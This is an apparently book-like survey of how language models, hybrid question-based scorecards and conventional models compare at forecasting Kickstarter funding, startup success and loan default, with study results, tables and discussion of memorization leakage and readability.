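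### The Kickstarter tournament

Income is a fact about the present, and these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested newer models on outcomes that nobody yet knew. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, they had 19 language models predict which of 30 US technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, and they posted the predictions publicly before the results were known. All 30 projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still open for funding when the models made their predictions.

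Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages. The summaries left out the product's name, the site and the money raised so far. For each pair of projects, a model wrote a short analysis and then predicted which would raise more money. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. Each project's rank depended on how many of its 58 comparisons it won. This method produces a ranking without probabilities, so it can't show whether the models were calibrated.

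The human judges were 346 managers, who each judged three pairs of projects, and three MBA-trained investors, who each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. The researchers pooled the managers' choices into one ranking, then measured how well each ranking matched the money raised, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
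|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

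The 0.74 figure is also the highest of 19, so luck probably contributed to it. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.63 and the high-effort version of GPT-5 about 0.69. That round was harder because more of the projects raised almost nothing and were difficult to rank. The choice of model mattered a great deal. In the first round, Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the language models, despite strong results on general benchmarks.

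An investor cares more about finding the few big winners than about ordering the failures. The five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks and an expected 19% for random picks. Several language models' picks also raised more than 83%. But two projects brought in 78% of the top five's money, so this measure depends mostly on whether a forecaster picked both.

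The language models beat people in the tournament, but it included no trained model, scorecard or simple rule, so it doesn't show that they would beat one of those. Csaszar and colleagues didn't check this, but they list every project's category and total, which is enough for a rough check. In the first round, the eight projects that raised the most were all physical products. A simple rule based on this would rank every project that Kickstarter lists under apps, software or web below all the others. This rule has a rank correlation of 0.63 with the money raised, well above the best investor's 0.45.

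That figure overstates the rule's accuracy, because the rule was drawn from the same 30 results. Applied unchanged to the 26 projects in the second round, the rule scores 0.58, below Gemini 2.5 Pro and high-effort GPT-5 but above GPT-5 Mini (0.49). The samples are small, and the rule is much worse at finding winners. It leaves 13 projects tied for first place in the first round, and five picked at random from those would on average have raised only 42% as much as the true top five. The best language models did better than the rule, but the rule is a single yes/no question and would still have beaten every human forecaster on rank correlation. So while the tournament is good evidence for using a language model instead of an investor's unaided judgement, it is weak evidence for using one instead of a readable model.

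### Startups with few known outcomes

*Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* (Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel, 2026) did include trained models for comparison. It used data as of the end of 2015 on 4,034 US startups founded between 2013 and 2015. A startup counted as a success if it raised more money, went public or was acquired in the next five years, and 35% did.

For each startup, the method searched about 3,200 others with known outcomes for those with the most similar descriptions and columns. With 50 examples, it put the 25 most similar successes and the 25 most similar failures into a prompt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned "SUCCESS" or "FAILURE". The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a method classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

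| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, 50 most similar examples | 71.3% |
| Language model, 50 random examples | 70.2% |
| Language model, no examples | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, trained on the 50 most similar | 63.2% |
| Random forest, same 50 | 63.1% |
| Boosted trees, same 50 | 62.4% |

With no examples, the language model did about as well as models trained on 50 examples. Text helped here too. With 50 examples, the language model reached 60.6% from the columns alone, 65.0% from the descriptions alone and 71.3% from both.

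The language model's advantage depends partly on the measure. Its precision was slightly lower than the logistic regression's, with 59.6% of its predicted successes correct compared with 60.3%. Its lead came from recall, because it found 67% of the successes and the regression found 41%. An investor using F0.5, which weights precision more heavily than recall, would still prefer the language model, by about 0.61 to 0.55.

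The comparison with trained models also has an awkward design. Maarouf and colleagues trained those models only on the 50 most similar startups from a pool of 3,200, so that every method used the same evidence. This isolates how well each method uses a handful of cases, but an investor with all 3,200 outcomes could train a scorecard on the whole pool, and the comparison doesn't show how well that would work. An investor with only 50 known outcomes couldn't select examples this way, so the result for random examples is more useful to them. They could reproduce it with any 50 cases, and it came within about a point of the best result, though no trained model was given the same random 50.

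More elaborate systems have also beaten stronger trained models. In *Analyze Like a Venture Capitalist*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model reason over selected parts of the network linking startups and investors. This raised F1 by 5.9% and precision among the top five picks by 22.1% over the best earlier methods. An earlier version, *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025), defines success as raising more money within a year of a first funding round. That outcome depends largely on other investors' decisions, so a model could predict it well and still be poor at finding companies that later earn money.

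### Outcomes the model may remember

Gemini 2.0 Flash came out years after the last outcomes in the Crunchbase study, which occurred in 2020, so its training text may well have included news of which startups raised money and which closed. Maarouf and colleagues replaced each company's name with "this company", but the description can still identify the company, especially if it mentions an unusual product or the founders' former employers. Part of the model's 65.2% score without examples could therefore come from memory, as did the hidden labels that Claude supplied in Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiment. *Beyond Isolated Investor* (2025), which tested language-model agents on Crunchbase data from 2013, acknowledges that some leakage from training was unavoidable.

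Splitting the data by date keeps later outcomes out of a scorecard, because a scorecard is built only from the data the researcher supplies. The split doesn't protect against leakage in a language model, because its training text may already include those outcomes and the researcher usually can't check. VCBench, a benchmark built from founders' careers, tries to address this problem by anonymising the records. The Kickstarter tournament avoided it by using outcomes that hadn't happened yet.

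That solution is slow when the outcome takes years. *YC Bench* (2026) shortens the wait by testing whether models can predict which startups in a batch from Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, will do best in the short term. It uses mentions in Google search as a sign of attention, but attention is only loosely related to whether a company will ever repay its investors.

Memorization is a bigger problem for testing these models than for using them. When a lender scores a new applicant, the model can't have memorized the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. But a lender that chose the model for a test score inflated by memorization may get worse predictions than it expected. The lender can reduce this risk by testing the model on its own private loan records, which are unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

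### Forecasting events and scoring people

Forecasting contests also use outcomes that have not happened yet, and language models have improved quickly in them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares bots built on language models with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer of 2026, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the close result depended on using only the best bots.

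The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and ForecastBench is the institute's own test. The forecasting company Good Judgment disputes how much this result means in *Not So Fast*, which objects that some questions meant to cover real-world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from sports databases.

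An advocate of language-model scoring can argue from these results that the best systems can weigh mixed evidence and give sensible probabilities for things that haven't happened yet. This is a fair reply to the claim that language models only repeat what they have read, but the results don't carry over easily to loans. A question about a World Cup or a central bank comes with news coverage and expert commentary, and a good forecaster gains by finding and combining them. Almost nobody has written about an ordinary loan applicant. The lender instead has a short record and the outcomes of thousands of similar people, which is the kind of evidence a scorecard is built to use. Startups fall in between, since a founder may have a public history and a market that others have analysed, but few investors have thousands of past cases of their own.

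## The case for splitting the work between a language model and a rule

A lender could have a language model read an applicant's letter without letting it score the applicant. The model would answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the letter explains a missed payment and whether the cause has since gone away, and a scorecard would turn the answers into a decision. In a hybrid like this, a language model writes or answers questions and a readable rule makes the prediction.

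Advocates of hybrids agree that much of the useful information about people is in text, and that language models are good at reading it. But they think a model can be good at reading a record and poor at weighing what it contains. Expert doctors showed this pattern in a study that the psychologist Robyn Dawes describes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each patient, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant variables and bad at combining them.

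In a hybrid, the language model codes each case by answering a set of questions, as the doctors did, and an arithmetic rule combines the answers. Every applicant faces the same questions, and the lender can delete any it thinks are unfair or irrelevant. These advantages don't show that a hybrid predicts better than asking the model for a score.

### How Rule Forest works

Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Rule Forest (RRF)*, built a hybrid that uses short text profiles to predict which startup founders will succeed. The November 2026 version calls the hybrid Rule Forest, and the results given here come from that version unless stated otherwise. A founder counts as successful if their company went public or was sold for more than $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. Unsuccessful founders' companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million and did none of these things.

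The researchers first set aside some founders whose outcomes they know and use them only for writing questions. In an earlier version of the paper, they showed a language model ten successful and ten unsuccessful founders in each prompt and asked for ten YES/NO questions that might tell the two groups apart. Twenty-five prompts produced 250 questions, but only 65 remained after the researchers removed those with nearly identical wording.

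A language model then answers every remaining question for every other founder, which turns each profile into a row of YES and NO answers. Two questions with different wording can still get nearly the same answers, so the method compares them by Hamming distance, which is the share of founders for whom the answers differ. If two questions differ for fewer than 15% of founders, it keeps only the one with the higher F0.5. It ranks the survivors by F0.5, each treated as a predictor on its own, and puts the top N on the card. The card flags a founder when at least T of the N answers are YES:

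score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N, flag if score ≥ T

Each x is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The method sets the number of questions, N, and the threshold, T, by trying combinations on past founders. This usually gave eight questions and a threshold of six.

Griffin and colleagues print the card for one founder, who had degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, had co-founded several companies and had held a senior post at a public technology company. In shortened form it reads:

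| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Well-known personal brand or media presence? | YES |
| Experience in venture capital? | YES |
| Advisory board of a large company? | YES |
| Founded several companies? | YES |
| Top executive at an earlier startup? | YES |
| Advanced degree from a top university? | YES |
| Expert in the startup's field? | YES |
| Mainly technical background? | NO |

The founder's score of 7 is above the threshold of 6, so the card flags a likely success, and the company did succeed. An investor can see that the founder would have kept the flag with one fewer YES and lost it with two fewer. Medicine has long used rules of this kind. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to build clinical checklists that require N of M items, partly because busy staff can apply a simple count consistently.

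### The test on 8,204 founders

The researchers tested the card on 8,204 founders, of whom 158 (1.9%) succeeded. They divided the founders into ten parts, built the card on nine and tested it on the tenth, then rotated the parts. They repeated this whole procedure ten times. They also learned weights for the same YES/NO answers using an elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks weights towards zero and drops some questions. In other comparisons, they asked a language model directly whether a founder would succeed, or turned the profile into numbers in a conventional way.

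| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on the same questions | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Rule Forest, equal weights | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| o3, asked directly with a few examples | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly without examples | 0.079 | 0.139 | 0.087 |
| Keyword features, learned weights | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.066 |
| Text embeddings, boosted trees | 0.121 | 0.014 | 0.047 |

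(Embeddings are long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and nobody can read them.)

Rule Forest's precision of 0.103 is low, but its shortlist would save an investor a lot of time. The shortlist has about 120 founders, roughly 13 of them successful. An investor picking profiles at random would need about 660 to find as many. The shortlist also misses about 145 of the 158 successes, and a miss rate that high would be unacceptable for a lender trying to catch defaults.

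The test doesn't show which of the leading methods is best. Griffin and colleagues resampled the founders 10,000 times to see how much the results depend on who was in the sample. The 95% interval for the vote's lead in F0.5 over the learned weights runs from −0.032 to +0.035, and for its lead over o3 from −0.034 to +0.055. They conclude that the simple card causes no measurable loss of accuracy. That is true, but an interval this wide is also consistent with a real loss of a third in F0.5. Small changes in set-up also change the results. In the earlier version of the paper, the vote scored 0.102, learned weights 0.080 and keyword features 0.086, so the equal-weight vote seemed to have a clear lead, which has since disappeared.

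The direct prompts were also a fairly weak baseline. They used o3, which OpenAI released in early 2025, and asked it for only a yes or no. A newer model that gave each founder a probability might well do better, though the card might also improve if a newer model answered its questions.

### Changing who writes the questions

Because the card is readable, an expert can add to it. A partner at an early-stage venture firm wrote eight questions, which replaced eight of the model's questions in the pool and went through the same ranking. The shortlist shrank from about 120 founders, 13 of whom succeeded, to about 60, 10 of whom succeeded. Precision rose from 0.103 to 0.164, recall fell from 0.080 to 0.064, and F0.5 rose from 0.097 to 0.125.

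This would be a large gain for an afternoon's work, but the interval for the rise in precision runs from −0.007 to +0.135, so chance could explain it. The researchers also loosened the filter that removes duplicate questions, lowering its threshold from 0.15 to 0.01 for the expert version only. They did this because three of the expert's questions get a YES for only 1% to 4% of founders. Two questions that rarely get a YES must get the same answer for nearly everyone, so the usual filter would treat them as duplicates even if they never picked out the same founder. The change left the expert version with 47 to 49 questions to choose from, against 21 to 24. The looser filter may not explain the gain, because the original card did slightly worse when they lowered its threshold to 0.10, but they do not report its result at 0.01.

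The expert version did beat o3 on short lists. On a list of about 60 founders, its precision was 0.150, against 0.077 for o3, and here the interval for the difference just excludes zero. But o3 had flagged 402 founders without ranking them, so the comparison treats all 402 as equally good. When the card also flagged 402 founders, the two had the same precision.

The model that wrote the questions mattered more than the way of combining the answers:

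| Question writer | Equal weights, F0.5 | Learned weights, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

GPT-5.2 is by far the best of these models at reasoning, but its questions performed worst. Griffin and colleagues point out that it produced far fewer distinct questions, so its card had less variety to draw on. The choice of founders can't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 (the interval is +0.005 to +0.097). But question writing is also partly random, and redrawing the founders doesn't measure that randomness. If each model wrote only one set of questions, as the earlier version describes, GPT-5.2's set may have been unusually weak by chance. Either way, a firm using this method has to test the questions it gets, because it can't assume that a better model will write better ones.

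### Why a plain count can match learned weights

Dawes collected studies in which linear models did surprisingly well with weights that nobody had optimised. He called these improper linear models. One such model gives every question the same weight, even though some must matter more than others. Three of the studies compared human judges, equal weights and weights fitted by regression. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, and the fitted weights were tested on cases that were not used to fit them.

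| Prediction | People | Inputs | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every comparison. Fitted weights predicted better than equal weights only in the study of psychiatric patients, which had 78 people per input, while the Illinois study had nine. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 observations per input before they predict new cases better than equal weights.

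One reason is that getting the weights somewhat wrong does little harm, as long as each weight has the right sign. If X and Y are unrelated inputs on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Rule Forest roughly meets the sign condition, because a question on which YES went with failure would get a low F0.5 and be left off the card.

Estimation error explains the rest. Suppose 40% of successful founders and 30% of unsuccessful ones would get a YES on some question. Among thousands of unsuccessful founders, the observed share will be very close to 30%. But with only 15 successes, the number of YES answers will typically fall anywhere from 4 to 8, or 27% to 53%. A learned weight reflects this chance variation, so a useful question may look worthless in one sample and decisive in another. With 158 successes, the typical range narrows to between 36% and 44%, and the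 weight becomes more reliable. A count weights every question equally, so it avoids this error, although chance still affects which questions get on to the card.

According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), equal weights can outperform estimated ones when the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences in importance, but this doesn't show that linear models are better in new environments. People who combine economic forecasts have the same problem. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), estimated weights outperformed equal ones in simulations even with few observations, but brought no clear or consistent benefit on real inflation and exchange-rate data.

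Griffin and colleagues tested how many successes a sample needs before learned weights perform as well as the vote. At a base rate of 1.9%, with 15 successes in the sample, the vote had an F0.5 of 0.088 and the learned weights 0.043. With all 158 successes, the vote had 0.096 and the learned weights 0.092. At a base rate of 5%, the learned weights matched the vote at about 100 successes and then did slightly better.

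The vote gains mainly from a shortage of successes, with a smaller effect from the base rate. Its lead was largest at 15 successes, whether the researchers held the base rate or the sample size fixed. When they kept all 158 successes and raised the base rate by removing unsuccessful founders, the learned weights moved slightly ahead, as at VCBench's 9% rate. Learned weights had the larger gap between training and test results in 18 of the 20 combinations, which fits the estimation-error account. With few successes, the questions the learned weights relied on also changed more from one part of the data to another.

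A test on Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world, showed a similar pattern. The task was to predict which loans would expire before reaching their funding goal, not which borrowers would repay. Learned weights did slightly better on the full data. When the researchers removed some of the expired loans, the vote did better at every lower expiry rate they tried, including 1.9%. The gaps were small. Removing expired loans lowers both their number and their base rate, so this test can't separate the effects of the two. The result still makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to founders.

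A count is a sensible first choice for an investor with a few dozen successes on record. But a consumer lender with thousands of past defaults has little reason to give up learned weights, especially since a scorecard with fitted points is just as readable.

### Trees that a language model helps to build

Several hybrids build a tree, which, unlike a count, can express the lender's earlier rule that a missed payment matters only when debt is high. *GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) replaces the column tests in an ordinary decision tree with questions about text. GPT-4o-mini reads founders' profiles in batches of 250 and summarises what the successful founders have in common. It then merges the summaries and proposes up to three questions for each type of information in the profile. A language model answers each question for the founders at that point in the tree, and the tree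 grows by the usual greedy search on Gini impurity.

On 9,892 founders, of whom 9.9% succeeded, GPTree averaged 37.3% precision, with a recall of 27.1%. GPT-4o, asked directly, had a precision of 15.7% and a recall of 14.5%. GPTree's precision ranged from about 20% to 51%, depending on which founders the researchers used for building and testing. Experts then spent two days rebuilding and cutting branches, which raised precision to 40.8% but lowered recall to 23.4%, and F0.5 hardly changed.

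GPTree did less well on harder data. When Griffin and colleagues ran it on their founders, at a base rate of 1.9%, its F0.5 was 0.071, below both the vote and the direct prompts. This is probably in part because a tree keeps dividing the cases. If each split halves 158 successes, only about ten are left in each group after four splits, so the next question can be judged only on those ten, while every question on a flat card can be judged on all 158. Size is also a problem. Xiong and colleagues let their trees grow 18 levels deep, and an investor could follow one founder's path through such a tree but could hardly keep the whole rule in mind.

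Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, designed a method for the opposite situation, where the data are already in columns but hardly any outcomes are known. Their language model is given the names and types of the columns but no records. It writes simple tests, such as whether age is at least 20, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. At each point in the tree, the method takes the tests with the highest confidence and uses the few labelled cases to pick the one that leaves the lowest Gini impurity. Finally, the language model reviews each path and changes the prediction at its end if it rates its confidence in a different one above 70%. The trees are only three or four levels deep.

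With two examples of each outcome, this method averaged 75% accuracy over eight public datasets, compared with 68% for logistic regression, 64% for an ordinary greedy tree and 63% for GPTree. The advantage shrinks as examples accumulate. On Nursery, a dataset of applications to nursery schools, the accuracies were:

| Labelled examples in total | Qiu and colleagues' tree | Greedy tree | Logistic regression | GPTree |
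|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.351 | 0.505 | 0.326 |
| 12 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.670 | 0.780 |
| 24 | 0.818 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.741 |
| 48 | 0.840 | 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.720 |

An ordinary greedy tree matched the new method at 12 examples, and logistic regression overtook it at 48. On two other datasets, the new method still led logistic regression at 32 examples, but by about two points on one and less than one on the other. The language model's background knowledge therefore substitutes for a few dozen cases here, which helps someone with five cases a great deal but makes very little difference to a bank with many cases.

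That knowledge comes through the column names. When Qiu and colleagues hid the names and the task description, the language models' direct predictions became much less accurate. Some of the datasets are so well known that a model may have memorised parts of them, but the researchers repeated the comparison on six newer ones.

Even small amounts of data still matter. *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) describes a method that uses none. A language model proposes each split and estimates the share of each outcome on either side, and the method calculates impurity from those estimates. At first the estimates were so confident that many trees stopped after a single node, and the researchers had to add instructions against overconfidence. In a comparison by Qiu and colleagues, this method averaged 56%, while Qiu and colleagues'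 own method reached 75% with two examples of each outcome.

Combining a language model with trees doesn't guarantee a readable result. *LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model rewrites the rules of many trees into a new rule, which is then used to correct the errors of the whole collection. The prediction comes from all the trees plus a correction, so it is no easier to follow than a random forest's.

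### Evidence from outside Vela

Rule Forest and GPTree come largely from Vela Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, working with researchers at Oxford. The firm benefits from a reputation for picking startups well, so it has a stake in these results. It also chose the founders, the definition of success and most of the competing methods. Griffin and colleagues have released their anonymised data and code, so others can check the work.

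Some of Vela's other results need more caution. In *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction*, Kumar, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate founders on qualities such as how well their skills match their startup, and fed the ratings to a mixture of boosted trees, a random forest and text embeddings. Precision was 10.4 times the base rate with the model's ratings and 4.6 times without them. This suggests the ratings carry information, though the final predictor isn't readable. But the system's predictions of how much money each startup would raise were also off by only 4% on average. That accuracy is hard to believe for early-stage companies, and information from after the investment may have slipped into the inputs.

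Independent support comes from a team at Amazon Web Services. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes/no features, answer them for each case and pass the answers to a logistic regression. The model then saw which cases the regression got wrong and which features had contributed nothing, and wrote replacements. The method kept a new set only if it did better on past cases. The table shows accuracy on test sets of 100 cases, averaged over three of them:

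| Task | Hybrid | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit risk | 69.0% | 50.7% |
| Emotion in online comments | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Topic of a news story | 81.3% | 89.7% |

When asked directly, the model called 81% of applicants in the credit data risky, though only half were, and did no better than chance. The same model wrote the features for the hybrid, so it could supply useful tests but failed to combine them, much like the doctors with their biopsies. On news topics, asking the model directly worked better than the hybrid. A story's topic is mostly clear from its text, and reducing that text to ten yes/no answers loses information.

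The credit result is weaker support for hybrids than it looks, because the hybrid's features were cut-offs on existing columns, such as whether the borrower was using more than 40% of the available revolving credit. A standard tree algorithm finds cut-offs like that without a language model. The hybrid was 69% accurate on the home-equity records from the FICO challenge, which is respectable given that it learned from only 400 records. An ordinary seven-leaf tree trained on the full dataset was about 72% accurate.

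Results on unstructured data are mixed. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), 29 readable features reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for 3,205 hand-engineered ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Features that the language model wrote without seeing any data were among the best when only a few were allowed, but adding more soon stopped helping. *ClinStructor* (2025), which turned clinical notes into answers to up to 50 questions, reports that the conversion often made predictions worse. How much a hybrid loses therefore depends on how much of the relevant information fits into a short list of questions.

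### Unverified answers

The main objection to hybrids is that only the rule is readable. Anyone can check that seven YES answers exceed a threshold of six, but nobody has confirmed the language model's answers. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the card's interpretability to how it adds up the answers. Xiong and colleagues found that rewording a question could change the model's answers, and that the model sometimes made up an answer when the profile didn't contain the information.

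The printed example shows how hard it can be to check the answers. The card lists venture-capital experience, which doesn't appear in the abridged profile beside it, and a top job at an earlier startup, whereas the profile lists a top job at a public company. The full profile may support both answers, but if both were wrong, the correct score would be 5 and the founder would not have been flagged.

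Even a modest error rate matters near the threshold. If each of the eight answers is independently wrong 5% of the time, a founder who truly meets six of the criteria would lose the flag about 24% of the time, and one who truly meets five would gain it about 11% of the time. Systematic errors would be worse. If the model tended to call anyone from a famous university an expert in their field, the card would count the university twice, but a reader would see two separate reasons.

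A language model's memory of its training data can affect its answers as well as its scores. A model that identified the founder behind an anonymised profile could answer YES to a question about media presence because of fame that came after the investment.

This objection applies at least as strongly to language-model scoring, where the model reads the same text and also weighs it. But a hybrid's answers are separate claims, many of which a person can check against the record. A firm could have staff answer the questions for 200 founders and measure how often the model's answers differ from theirs, which nobody can do with only a score of 0.82. Butler and colleagues recommend testing the accuracy of the answers separately from the accuracy of the predictions, and Griffin and colleagues leave a human audit to future work.

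Such a check works only if the questions have definite answers. Whether someone founded an earlier company is a matter of fact, but two careful readers could disagree about whether that person is an expert in the startup's field or has a strong personal brand. The more judgement a question needs, the closer the hybrid comes to language-model scoring with a scorecard added. Butler and colleagues tell their model to write only concrete features that it can read directly from the text. The problem largely disappears when a language model helps write the rule but doesn't apply it, as in Qiu and colleagues' trees or in systems where the model writes its rules as program code. But those rules need facts that are already in columns, so they can't use a letter or a profile until a person or a model has extracted the facts from it.

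## Loans and other data already in columns

Most of what a lender knows about an applicant is already in columns, so a scorecard can use it directly and a language model has no letter or profile to interpret. Researchers can therefore use loan data to measure directly how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to be readable. Separately, they can compare language models with models trained on past loans, whether or not those models are readable.

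### Logistic regression and the best credit models

Banks have mostly built their scorecards with logistic regression since the 1990s, so researchers usually compare other methods with it to measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) takes its baseline from a 2015 benchmark in which Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Methods that combine many models consistently scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher in AUC than logistic regression.

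Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, ran a newer comparison of 33 methods on 14 datasets. The smallest had 1,000 loans and the largest 532,428, and default rates ranged from 6.7% to 40%. Besides the familiar methods, they tested tabular foundation models, a recent kind of neural network. The developer usually trains such a network on a vast number of artificial tables, each generated by a randomly drawn set of cause-and-effect rules. In every table, the network has to predict the hidden outcomes of some rows from the visible outcomes of the others. A lender then gives the finished network its own past loans along with the new applicants, and the network estimates

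p(outcome | applicant's record, past loans)

in one pass, with no further training. These networks have learned general patterns in tables, but unlike language models they know nothing about mortgages or jobs.

| Model | Average AUC, 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 0.764 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.739 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.725 |
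| Logistic regression | 0.715 |

Logistic regression did worse than TabPFN-3 on all 14 datasets. On average, it trailed TabPFN-3 by 0.050 and CatBoost by 0.035, which is close to what Lessmann found a decade earlier.

These shortfalls are only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Banks usually cut each column into ranges before they fit a scorecard, so that predicted risk can rise steeply at one level of debt and flatten at another. Baesens and colleagues didn't do this to the numerical columns they gave logistic regression, which probably made it less accurate. They also tested no short trees, explainable boosting machines or rule ensembles, though they cite studies in which new readable methods often lost little accuracy. On the other hand, their logistic regression wasn't always readable, because when a dataset had more than 99 usable columns, they compressed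 it into at most 99 mixtures of columns, whose weights a loan officer couldn't interpret. A scorecard with ten inputs might be less accurate than their logistic regression.

There is less evidence on other readable models, but it is more favourable. In the FICO challenge, a readable additive model did at least as well as boosted trees. *Falling Trees* (2026) reports a test loss of about 0.29 for small trees on the same home-equity data, similar to that of GOSDT's seven-leaf tree. Another approach adds simple tree rules from a boosted model to a logistic regression as extra terms, which lets the regression express some interactions.

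Tuning also affects the size of the gap. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes XGBoost as one of the best black-box models for credit, but here it scored below a random forest and only 0.011 above logistic regression. Baesens and colleagues made 20 attempts to find good settings for each tunable method, and a bank that made more might get better results from XGBoost.

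### Small lenders and rare defaults

Simple models should fall least behind complex ones when there are few past cases. Baesens and colleagues tested this by shrinking nine large datasets. With 750 records, the boosted-tree model CatBoost had an average AUC of 0.677, barely above logistic regression's 0.673, but TabPFN-3 reached 0.700.

The same thing happened when they removed defaults from six large datasets:

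| Default rate | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

When defaults were very rare, logistic regression did better than CatBoost but still scored 0.029 below TabPFN-3. A small lender could once choose a scorecard knowing that a complex model would hardly do better on so little data. That is less true now, because a tabular foundation model has already learned from artificial tables much of what it couldn't learn from a small lender's own records.

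Logistic regression's one advantage was that its predicted default rate, averaged over the datasets, was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 points. This underestimate doesn't affect the ranking of applicants, but a bank that used the probabilities to set its reserves would set aside too little unless it corrected them first.

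### What a small AUC gap is worth

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, Beas and Díaz (2024) tested models on the Chilean financial regulator's records of 10,000 borrowers, 10% of whom defaulted within a year. Every model had the same ten inputs, such as recent missed payments, the ratio of debt to income and whether the borrower had a mortgage guarantee. Logistic regression, which is readable with so few inputs, had an AUC of 0.791, and LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, had 0.817. Each figure has a margin of error of just over 0.01.

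Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 10,000 would default, and approves the 80,000 with the lowest predicted risk. AUC alone doesn't determine how many defaulters get through, so the example also assumes that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow two bell curves of equal width. In that case

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two AUCs correspond to distances of 1.15 and 1.28, which give these results:

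| | Logistic regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 75,600 | 76,040 |
| Approved and would default | 4,400 | 3,960 |
| Default rate among approved | 5.5% | 4.95% |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 14,400 | 13,960 |

If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $6,000, replacing 440 defaulters with 440 repayers would raise the lender's profit by 440 × $7,000, or about $3.1 million, which is a 6% increase. A lender with 1,000 applicants would gain about $31,000, which might not pay for building and monitoring the more complicated model.

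With LightGBM, the better model, 440 more people who would repay get a loan. But both models turn away about 14,000 such people, so LightGBM would not help most of the creditworthy applicants whom the scorecard rejects.

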